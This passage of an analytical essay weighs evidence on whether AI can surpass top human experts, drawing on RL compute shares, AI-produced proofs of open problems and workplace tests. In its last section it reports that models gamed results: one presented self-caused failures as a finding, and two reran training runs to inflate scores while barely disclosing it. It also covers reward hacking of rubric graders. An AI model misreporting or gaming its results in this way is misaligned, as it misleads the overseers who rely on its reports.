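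The trend is fairly clear, but the rows don't all measure the same thing. Some give RL compute as a percentage of pre-training compute, and others as a percentage of the total. R1-Zero's RL compute, for example, was 3.75% of its pre-training compute, or 3.6% of the two combined. Several rows also count all post-training, which includes training the model to imitate worked solutions, so they give only an upper limit on RL compute.

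### Operations, chip-hours and research budgets

Compute can mean the number of arithmetic operations in a training run or the time that chips spend on it. The two are related by

chip-hours = operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

where utilisation is the fraction of the chip's top speed that the run achieves. RL has low utilisation because most of the work is writing rollouts one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. A few very long rollouts can also keep the rest of the system waiting.

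If pre-training and RL take the same number of operations but RL uses the chips half as efficiently, RL needs twice as many chip-hours. It then accounts for half of the operations but two thirds of the chip-hours.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, assumes a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for RL, with midpoints of 25% and 12.5%. Its appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1% to 10%, and typical values there would make RL about seven times less efficient than pre-training.

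| RL's share of operations | Share of chip-hours if RL is half as efficient | Share if it is a seventh as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 44% |
| 50% | 67% | 88% |
| 80% | 89% | 97% |

A company could therefore report that RL takes up almost half of its chip time even though RL accounts for only a tenth of the operations. R1-Zero's figure appears to be a ratio of chip-hours, so its share of operations was probably smaller. If the SemiAnalysis chart also measures chip time, post-training and RL accounted for 89% of the chip time Anthropic and OpenAI used for the two stages, but perhaps only 53% to 80% of the operations.

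Chip-hours better reflect what a company is willing to pay, but neither measure shows how much experience the model gets. Lambert reproduces a Microsoft AI chart of a million rollouts from one day of a production run, in which the median attempt took 7 minutes for mathematics and science problems and 93 minutes for software engineering tasks. A company that switched its RL training from mathematics and science to software engineering could therefore greatly increase its chip-hours without giving the model any more attempts to learn from. Some of the compute also goes to other language models, which grade attempts that no program can check, or monitor the model for misbehaviour. OpenAI has estimated that such monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors.

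The boundary between pre-training and RL is also blurred. Kourabi and Patel describe companies saving rollouts from earlier RL runs and adding them to mid-training, where the model goes back to predicting the next token. Because this applies the pre-training method to data from experience, a company could reasonably count the compute under either heading.

Final training runs use a minority of AI companies' research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 9.6%, went to final training runs, including post-training. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending before selling shares to the public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

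If RL had made up half of OpenAI's final training runs that year, that half would have been less than 5% of the research budget, and outsiders could not tell how the other 90% was divided. RL's share of a final run reflects the recipe a company settled on, while its share of all research compute also reflects what the company is still trying to learn and may be high simply because RL is new and needs more experiments.

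### Why the early growth was cheap

As Ord noted, scaling up RL costs little while it is a small part of the total. If RL starts at a fraction r of pre-training compute, using ten times as much multiplies the total by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL before, relative to pre-training | Total after ten times more RL | RL's new share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 9% |
| 3.75% (R1-Zero) | 1.33 times | 27% |
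| 10% | 1.8 times | 50% |
| 100% | 5.5 times | 91% |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times | 99% |

DeepSeek could have given R1-Zero ten times as much RL by using a third more compute. A developer's first few tenfold increases in RL are therefore weak evidence that it is confident RL will scale, because even a developer with doubts could spare the compute to try them.

Growth in total spending has eased this constraint. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

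Combining these growth rates with the SemiAnalysis shares gives a rough estimate of how spending changed. If the total grew three- to fourfold a year, it rose by a factor of about 20 to 45 over the chart's eleven quarters. Pre-training's share fell nearly tenfold, so spending on it still rose by a factor of about 2 to 5. Spending on post-training and RL rose by a factor of roughly 200 to 500, or seven- to tenfold a year.

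That pace can't last, because at 55% of all compute, RL's share could not even double. Once the share can't rise further, RL compute can grow only as fast as the companies' total spending. At three- to fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about two years instead of one. If each tenfold increase brings an equal gain, as most of the measured curves suggest, gains from more RL alone should come about half as fast unless the methods become more efficient. This is compatible with Ord's revised forecast of an appreciable slowdown from 2027. The same slowdown would happen under all three trajectories, so it would not by itself show a cap on ability.

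### Pre-training is still improving

A rising share for RL might mean that companies have run out of useful text. Kantrowitz (2026) takes roughly this view in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reading the growth of RL work at Scale AI as a sign that traditional training has hit some limits. By February, more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a contractor to several large developers, involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

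The evidence from pre-training is more encouraging. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), Magic, a start-up that builds programming models, reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the operations, for around $500,000. Magic then used ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, to train a model that predicted unseen text better than every open base model the company tested. It estimates that matching this result with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million. The improvement came from dozens of changes to the model's design, the training method and the choice of data.

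To measure this, Magic compared how well the models predicted private code, recent research papers and solutions to private mathematics problems. It found its own model 48 times as efficient as DeepSeek's on the code, 45 times on the papers and 127 times on the mathematics. Magic aimed its model at programming and AI research and gave low priority to subjects such as local news, so part of the gain may come from specialising. Better prediction of human text also does not necessarily mean better work, as the Go networks showed. By Magic's account, other developers have become more efficient too. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and Meta's Muse Spark was 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2.

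Companies have also continued to invest in pre-training. Kourabi and Patel credit OpenAI's gains over 18 months to post-training alone, since o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o. This would be the best evidence for RL in the disclosures because the base model is fixed, but they also say that OpenAI updated its models' knowledge through mid-training, which means more text. Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a lot from larger pre-training in the same period. Google did so with a small RL budget, so similar progress was evidently possible with very different shares of compute going to RL.

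Cursor used up to 85% of one model's compute for its own training on top of Moonshot's base model. It then announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute in total, which suggests it still thinks the base model matters. Rush reports that lowering the loss in pre-training improved Composer's results after RL. This is consistent with the chess experiments, where the best share of compute for RL rose with the budget but stayed below half.

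Text is probably still useful for training. Companies more likely shifted compute toward RL because it had received too little and offered better returns at the margin. They may also have copied each other, since few would want to be the one that held back. More efficient pre-training also automatically lowers pre-training's share of compute, because a company can reach the same base model with less compute and use the savings for RL.

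### What share should move a forecast

Companies' spending on RL reflects the results they expect, and it is somewhat informative because they can see internal results that outsiders can't. But they have been wrong before about which methods would scale. If RL had a 70% chance of reaching its present share of training compute under either the experience-scaling or the checkable-only trajectory, and a 55% chance under a cap at the level of the best humans, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.3 against the cap. The ratio should be at most 1.1 for anyone who has already counted the published RL curves, since results like those are a large part of why companies spend the money.

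The share of training compute spent on RL is almost no help in distinguishing checkable-only from experience-scaling. To do that, a forecaster would need to know what the models are practising. Kourabi and Patel describe RL spreading to healthcare and financial modelling, but programming tasks remain the most in demand. Scale AI's Chetan Rane told Kantrowitz that practice generalises to some extent, with "fundamental limitations".

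A larger update would need RL to take more than half of the operations (not chip-hours) in final training runs for at least two years and two generations of newly pre-trained models. Total training compute would also have to grow about tenfold over that time, so that the spending is a real sacrifice. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL would have to hold steady on a measure without a maximum score, even after the models had passed the best human experts on it. If this combination had a 50% chance under experience-scaling or checkable-only and a 15% chance under the cap, it would count against the cap by more than three to one. Most of that weight would come from the steady gains. The same RL share with fading gains would be a reason to move towards the cap, because companies would be spending more and more on practice that no longer taught their models much.

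If several leading companies cut RL to below a quarter of their training operations while their budgets were still growing, a ratio of about 3 in favour of the cap would be reasonable. A forecaster would first have to rule out that the companies had found a way to get the same improvement from far fewer rollouts.

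## Results on open problems that the best experts had not solved

A company's compute budget shows how much it expects models to improve through practice. Open research problems test more directly whether AI has passed the best humans, because models had no human solution to copy.

The change in 2026 was abrupt. In September 2025, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that AI could help an expert who was stuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fourteen months later, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he presumes any proof from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise (Aaronson, 2026).

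### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 25 prime numbers up to 100, and primes become rarer among larger numbers. A formula estimates how many lie below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how far that estimate can be from the true count. Mathematicians usually state it as the claim that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some simple ones already understood, lie on a single line.

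In August 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. The previous best lower bound was 41.6%, and the improvement drew on decades of earlier research.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it. He dates the first steps to 6 October. Alpöge had prepared for this problem since he was a student, and he chose the direction. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. By then Claude was using a part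 of number theory that Alpöge says he has not mastered.

He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. His attempt at a readable version had passed 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked the code independently. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written checker found no errors in almost 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results. Lean can't verify that a formal theorem is the one people meant, so Rubinstein also explained why the formal statements express the Riemann hypothesis. Five days after the announcement, Luke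 Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version that they had rewritten with Claude. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and passed the same kinds of checks.

Alpöge's role makes this result harder to interpret. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) is unsure how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill in using AI and how much reflects access to better models and more compute. Romero quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who describes Alpöge and the AI as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". If all the results were like this one, a forecaster could conclude that AI surpasses the best experts only when one of them is guiding it.

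### A conjecture about quantum computers

Quantum computers can factorise large numbers far faster than ordinary computers can with any known method, because the problem contains a hidden repeating pattern. In the late 2000s, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could have a similar advantage on random data, which almost never contains such a pattern. They measured the advantage by how many times each computer has to look at its input, a long string of 0s and 1s.

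They showed that for yes-or-no questions, the answer depends on a claim about polynomials. If a quantum computer looks at the input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2T and a value between 0 and 1. The claim, known as the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, is that any such polynomial has at least one bit with substantial influence, unless its value hardly varies. A bit's influence is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs.

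PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example with four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ always changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. To predict f, an ordinary computer should read x₄ first, fill in its value and then look for the most influential bit in the function that remains. If the conjecture is true, the computer needs to read relatively few bits before the rest hardly matter, so the quantum computer's advantage can't be exponential.

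The startup PSI (Physical Superintelligence) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a research system that ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and the proof passed a check in Lean. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems, and the final version also passed. David Turturean and Jim Halverson led the work. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, doesn't know how much the company's own software contributed and how much came from Claude. He believes the proof because of the Lean check and because human experts have read and understood it. Four of those experts, at MIT and Stanford, have already written an exposition of the proof. In August, they had proved a special case of what the conjecture predicts.

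### Hundreds of results with little human guidance

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results from an unreleased model. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), they "resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems, so not all are complete solutions. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. People chose the problems, but expert steering can't explain many of these solutions.

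One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Suppose someone wants to divide a network of people into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A known fast method guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum number of friendships between the groups. The conjecture implies that improving on this guarantee is also NP-hard, and it has similar consequences for many other problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he has known her. The AI's proof has a Lean certificate.

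Another problem is how many steps it takes to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers, called matrices. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps. Strassen's 1969 method takes fewer, and later researchers reduced the exponent further. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 9/4, and on 24 November the company released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

| Method | Exponent | Extra work when n doubles |
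|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best before October 2026 | About 2.37 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI, now proved optimal | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| What many experts expected to be possible | 2 | 4 times |

Aaronson found the proof of optimality more surprising than the faster method. He had never expected that proving the exponent is above 2 would be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

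Academics have had similar experiences with a model that anyone can use. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables joining a group of towns. Researchers had long known how to find one in time proportional to the number of possible links if the algorithm could make random choices, but not without them. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that needs no randomness. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

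The same month, OpenAI solved what Sophie Huiberts's post *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One solution is a method for linear programming, which means finding the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest diet that provides enough of every nutrient. The number of arithmetic steps it takes doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges always joins any two corners of a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. The proof checker Lean accepted the disproof. As recently as July, *Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent* (Black and Xue, 2026) studied variants of the conjecture as an open question.

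### New ideas or known tools

These results rule out the simplest form of copying, but the systems had read the published literature. Experts disagree more about how original the proofs are than about whether they are correct, and their assessments vary by result.

Some results mainly combine known tools. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved this in May using results from algebraic number theory, a field far from the question. The model's construction gave about n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε was roughly 10⁻³⁸. The mathematician Will Sawin soon improved the exponent to about 1.014. A system limited to pooled human knowledge could have made the original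 discovery, because both ingredients were in print and nobody had combined them.

The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture relies on published work, including ideas of Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. The MIT and Stanford experts told PSI that the proof "draws on and extends several lines of work" and combines them "in a rather magical way". Aaronson thinks that people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. Alpöge describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a descendant of an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for an analogous problem, with new ideas added to make it work for ordinary whole numbers.

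The Unique Games proof looks less familiar. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", a way of representing information that the proof can test for errors. The code resembled neither of the two she would have expected, and she called it "alien craziness". She still suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists. This was her reaction on the first night, before anyone had understood the argument, and it may turn out to rest on more familiar ideas.

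The systems also reached answers that most experts did not expect. Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the exponent for matrix multiplication was exactly 2. OpenAI's model also gave a positive answer to the Unitary Synthesis Problem, a question about building quantum operations that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. Most researchers had expected a negative answer. A model that had only absorbed the experts' judgement would have shared these expectations. The expectations evidently did not stop the systems, perhaps because a system that can check its own work finds out when the consensus is wrong.

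### What the laboratories disclose about training

To credit experience for this ability, a forecaster would need to know how the models learned it, and the laboratories have published little about that. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that the company began training its model on 28 August. By 21 September, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. That is a short time for a large pre-training run, so the training may have started from an existing base model and consisted mostly of reinforcement learning, but this is a guess. With the October results, OpenAI released ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the compute used and statistics on attempts, but its announcement doesn't describe the training data or the rewards.

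AlphaProof showed that formal proof suits reinforcement learning well. But a strong base model that thinks for several hours and checks its work might also solve some of these problems. The results therefore show that AI has passed the best experts at solving well-posed mathematical problems, but not how much of that ability came from practice.

A system's contribution can also be difficult to separate from earlier human work. The Navier–Stokes result that OpenAI announced in September followed years of research by people. In 2013, for example, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to find a scenario in which the equations for an idealised fluid might break down at the wall of a cylinder, according to Quanta Magazine. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins circulated before the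 announcement, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. A forecast shouldn't rest on any one result whose history is disputed, and there are hundreds of other results to draw on.

### How many problems the systems failed to solve

Announcements tend to report successes. If a company tried thousands of problems, a few solutions might mean only that some of the problems were easier than they looked.

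| Release | Problems attempted | Results | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 500 (rumour) | 10 | 2% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

The August figure comes from theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician's social media account that passed on hearsay from San Francisco. The October figure is OpenAI's own, as reported in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the problem lists differed and the October results include partial progress.

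Experts had worked hard on the famous problems among the 372 solved, though hardly anyone may have tried some of the others, and a 9% success rate on problems like those would mean little. Aaronson mentions graduate students and experts who built whole research programmes around his conjecture with Ambainis, and the Unique Games Conjecture received at least as much attention. Luck is also a poor explanation when different systems solve the same problem. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, and OpenAI released its own later that day. The conjecture is that the permanent, a quantity computed from a grid of numbers, can't be calculated by small circuits of additions and multiplications, although the very similar determinant can. The two proofs establish different lower limits on circuit size, which suggests that neither simply repeats the other.

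The failures also bear on whether AI has reached a ceiling. If it had, the hardest problems should have stayed unsolved while systems solved the easier ones. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, but a newer effort succeeded in November. OpenAI's October release did not include the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson assumed the company had tried it and wondered whether it was much harder than the others, but PSI announced a proof a month later.

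OpenAI could test this well by giving each new model the roughly 3,600 problems that the last one failed to solve, with the same compute per problem. If successive models kept solving a similar share, a ceiling would look unlikely. If the share fell quickly towards zero, the October results might have been a one-time gain from what the existing literature made possible.

### Why contest results count for less

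Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced in July that their systems had scored 100% on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The result is impressive but barely helps distinguish the three trajectories.

Olympiad problems are written by people who already know a solution, and they use standard techniques that a good student can apply within a few hours. Models have read many thousands of similar problems with worked answers. A system capped at the level of the best humans should therefore be able to get full marks eventually. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks, so we can't tell from the score which contestant, human or machine, was best. If a perfect score by 2026 had a 95% chance under experience-scaling or checkable-only and a 90% chance under the cap, the likelihood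 ratio is less than 1.1.

### Solving and understanding

In September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They also argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

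Several experts complained that particular proofs were hard to read or explained too little. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI's help, and many of its citations irrelevant or confusing. Romero quotes Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal calling the original release of the Riemann hypothesis proof "garbled", and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objecting that it doesn't answer the question "why?". Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. Persiflage is more cheerful. He compares the discovery to finding a book in a library, and writes that now mathematicians have the book, "the work on RH can begin".

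The contrast between correct proofs and poor explanations is what we would expect on the checkable-only trajectory, because Lean can score a proof but no program can reliably score whether an explanation gives a reader insight. There are also more mundane possible explanations. Companies were racing to release results and may have made little effort to train models in mathematical exposition. Alpöge posted his proof within days of finishing it. Sernau's shorter version also shows that AI can help tidy up a proof quickly, although a program can measure the number of lines.

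People also still choose nearly all the questions. The conjectures in these results came from Riemann, Khot, Valiant and other people who took a long time to develop a sense of which questions mattered. If a system proposed a conjecture or theory that specialists then spent years exploring, it would show a different kind of ability.

### How far to move a forecast

These results should lower the probability of a cap at the level of the best human experts much more than any of the evidence in the earlier sections. Suppose a forecaster in late 2025 had estimated the chance that, within about a year, AI would solve at least a dozen problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Reasonable estimates might have been 40% under either experience-scaling or checkable-only, and 2% under the cap. The likelihood ratio is then 20, so someone who began with a 50% probability of the cap should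 lower it to about 5%.

The ratio of 20 is for the whole year's results together, not for each of the 372, since most came from one model. It also already includes much of the smaller updates from scaling curves and compute spending, because those mattered largely as early signs that results like these might come.

The view that AI cannot surpass the best humans is no longer tenable in mathematics. Someone could still believe it about law, medicine or management, but that would amount to the checkable-only trajectory, in which AI surpasses the best humans only where a program can check the work.

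A cap at the pooled knowledge of all humans is harder to rule out. It predicts results like the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, but is less compatible with strange new constructions and answers that contradict the expert consensus. If this mix of results had a 40% chance without such a cap and a 15% chance with one, the likelihood ratio is about 2.7 in favor of no cap. This ratio depends heavily on Moshkovitz's first impressions and could fall if mathematicians find that the new constructions are known ones in a different form.

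The results barely distinguish checkable-only from experience-scaling, though the poor exposition slightly favours checkable-only, perhaps by 1.2 to 1. Aaronson hopes that he is watching a singularity only for the small part of the world that involves hard mathematical problems, which would be the checkable-only outcome. A similar run of discoveries in biology or materials science would be strong evidence against checkable-only, if the systems had to decide which experiments were worth doing and no existing simulator could score their ideas in advance.

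## Tests on work that no program can check

No program can check most professional work the way a proof checker checks a proof, because success is slow to appear, expensive to observe or a matter of judgement. Results on such work are the best evidence for distinguishing the checkable-only trajectory from the experience-scaling one.

AI currently does much better on work that a program can check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the fourth and hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. In the same season, the model failed to do the everyday work of a research organisation to the standard expected of the staff.

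### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks drawn from its own work in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

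Epoch graded the results against rubrics that listed the same requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it.

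The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic, it included too much information, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow. An Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart. The average excludes a basic charting task that Epoch dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

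The result was the same with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two and four others on real Epoch tasks in November, and none met the employee standard. Only days earlier, Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of benchmark results (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Models that score 65% may be meeting the easier requirements, so they may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job. Under a strict standard, the share of work accepted also stays low for a long time as models improve, then rises quickly. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, the model meets each with the same probability, and the client accepts the work only if it meets at least 19.

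| Chance of meeting each requirement | Share of work accepted |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 7% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 95% | 74% |

Real requirements aren't independent, so the actual rise would be less steep. But a low pass rate at a strict threshold is still weak evidence that models are far from passing. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, uses a threshold of 95%. Agents must search a client's records and notice issues the client may have overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. Surge AI sells training data, so it has some interest in showing that models still need more of it.

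### Typical professionals and the best ones

Other tests compare a model's work with a professional's. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts judge the two without knowing which is which, on more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Towards AI's *TAI #183* reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals on most of these tasks in late 2025.

Whole projects are harder. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects were worth $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's. In July 2026, Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 16.1% of the projects.

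Both tests compare models with competent professionals, so even a perfect score would not show that a model had surpassed the best ones. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, had early access to Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges that its work is often at expert level but still well behind people's in important parts of many tasks. He adds that the weaknesses are harder to describe than they used to be, because they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts.

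The closest thing to a test against outstanding work comes from AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Fable 5 achieved none of SDPO's improvement. Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch allowed for its slower training and counted only legitimate gains. Even those gains seem to have come from copying older methods.

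So models match typical professionals on many self-contained tasks but usually fall short on whole projects. None of these tests shows a model outperforming the best experts at work that needs human judges.

### Turning judgement into a reward

Developers would like models to practise this kind of work anyway. Without a true answer to check against, which verifiable rewards need, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out, they usually turn to a rubric, which another language model applies to each rollout. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard calculation:

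reward = (weight of the good features present + weight of the faults avoided) / total weight

A rubric for a legal memo might give 5 points for citing the controlling case, 3 for noticing a missed deadline and 4 for avoiding invented citations. A memo that cites the case and invents no citations, but overlooks the deadline, earns 9 of 12 points, or 75%. A blank page earns 4 points, or 33%, because it contains no invented citations.

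In a small demonstration, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated requirements. The model's answers did not grow steadily longer over 50 batches. Writing longer answers is a common way to impress a grader without improving. On a separate test that a program can check, the model did no worse on eight of nine kinds of instruction. Its biggest gain, 4.5 percentage points, was in following instructions about punctuation, which is not closely related to legal strategy.

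Rubrics can also improve training where answers are checkable. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning even when it reaches the right answer. It reports that mixing verifiable rewards with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

A rubric reintroduces a human limit because somebody has to decide in advance what good work contains. Even a brilliant argument earns nothing if the rubric's author never thought of it. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) build expert judgement into the reward this way in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. A model can also game the grader by, for example, mentioning every deadline that could matter, which may earn it credit for noticing the right one.

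Instead of writing down the requirements, a developer can train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. This model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, there is an 88% chance that people prefer A. If the raters can't distinguish a masterly brief from a good one, the two get the same score, which produces the cap on performance that Silver and Sutton expect from prejudgement. If the raters also tend to like confident or flattering answers, the model will learn to give them.

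Grounded rewards, such as a court's verdict, avoid this ceiling, but they are slow and noisy. If a better legal strategy raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 10,000 cases with each strategy, and a case can last years.

A model can also exploit noise. In Epoch's research experiment, both models reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. If each result varies by about 1 point from run to run, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average without any improvement in the method. In the transcripts, both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up did not mention them. This happened in a test, not during training, but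 training that rewarded the reported score would have encouraged it.

### Progress since 2025

Models are improving quickly at work that no program can check, but from a low level. When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By the following July, according to Import AI (2026), GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and Fable 5 16.1%. The best agent's odds of success therefore rose about 7.5-fold in nine months, or roughly 350 Elo points. At that rate, a model would match the freelancers in early 2027. But this extrapolation is based on only two dates, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that some of the gain came from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work.

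GDPval shows a similar rise. GPT-4o matched or beat professionals on 12.4% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 passed 50% little more than a year after GPT-4o had been the best model, which means the odds of matching or beating a professional rose at least sevenfold.

Epoch's record is harder to interpret because the tasks changed. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his job to AI, and it failed every task. One task was to move an article from Google Docs to two websites, but AI couldn't handle the footnotes. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, he estimated a 10% chance that AI could do that whole task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

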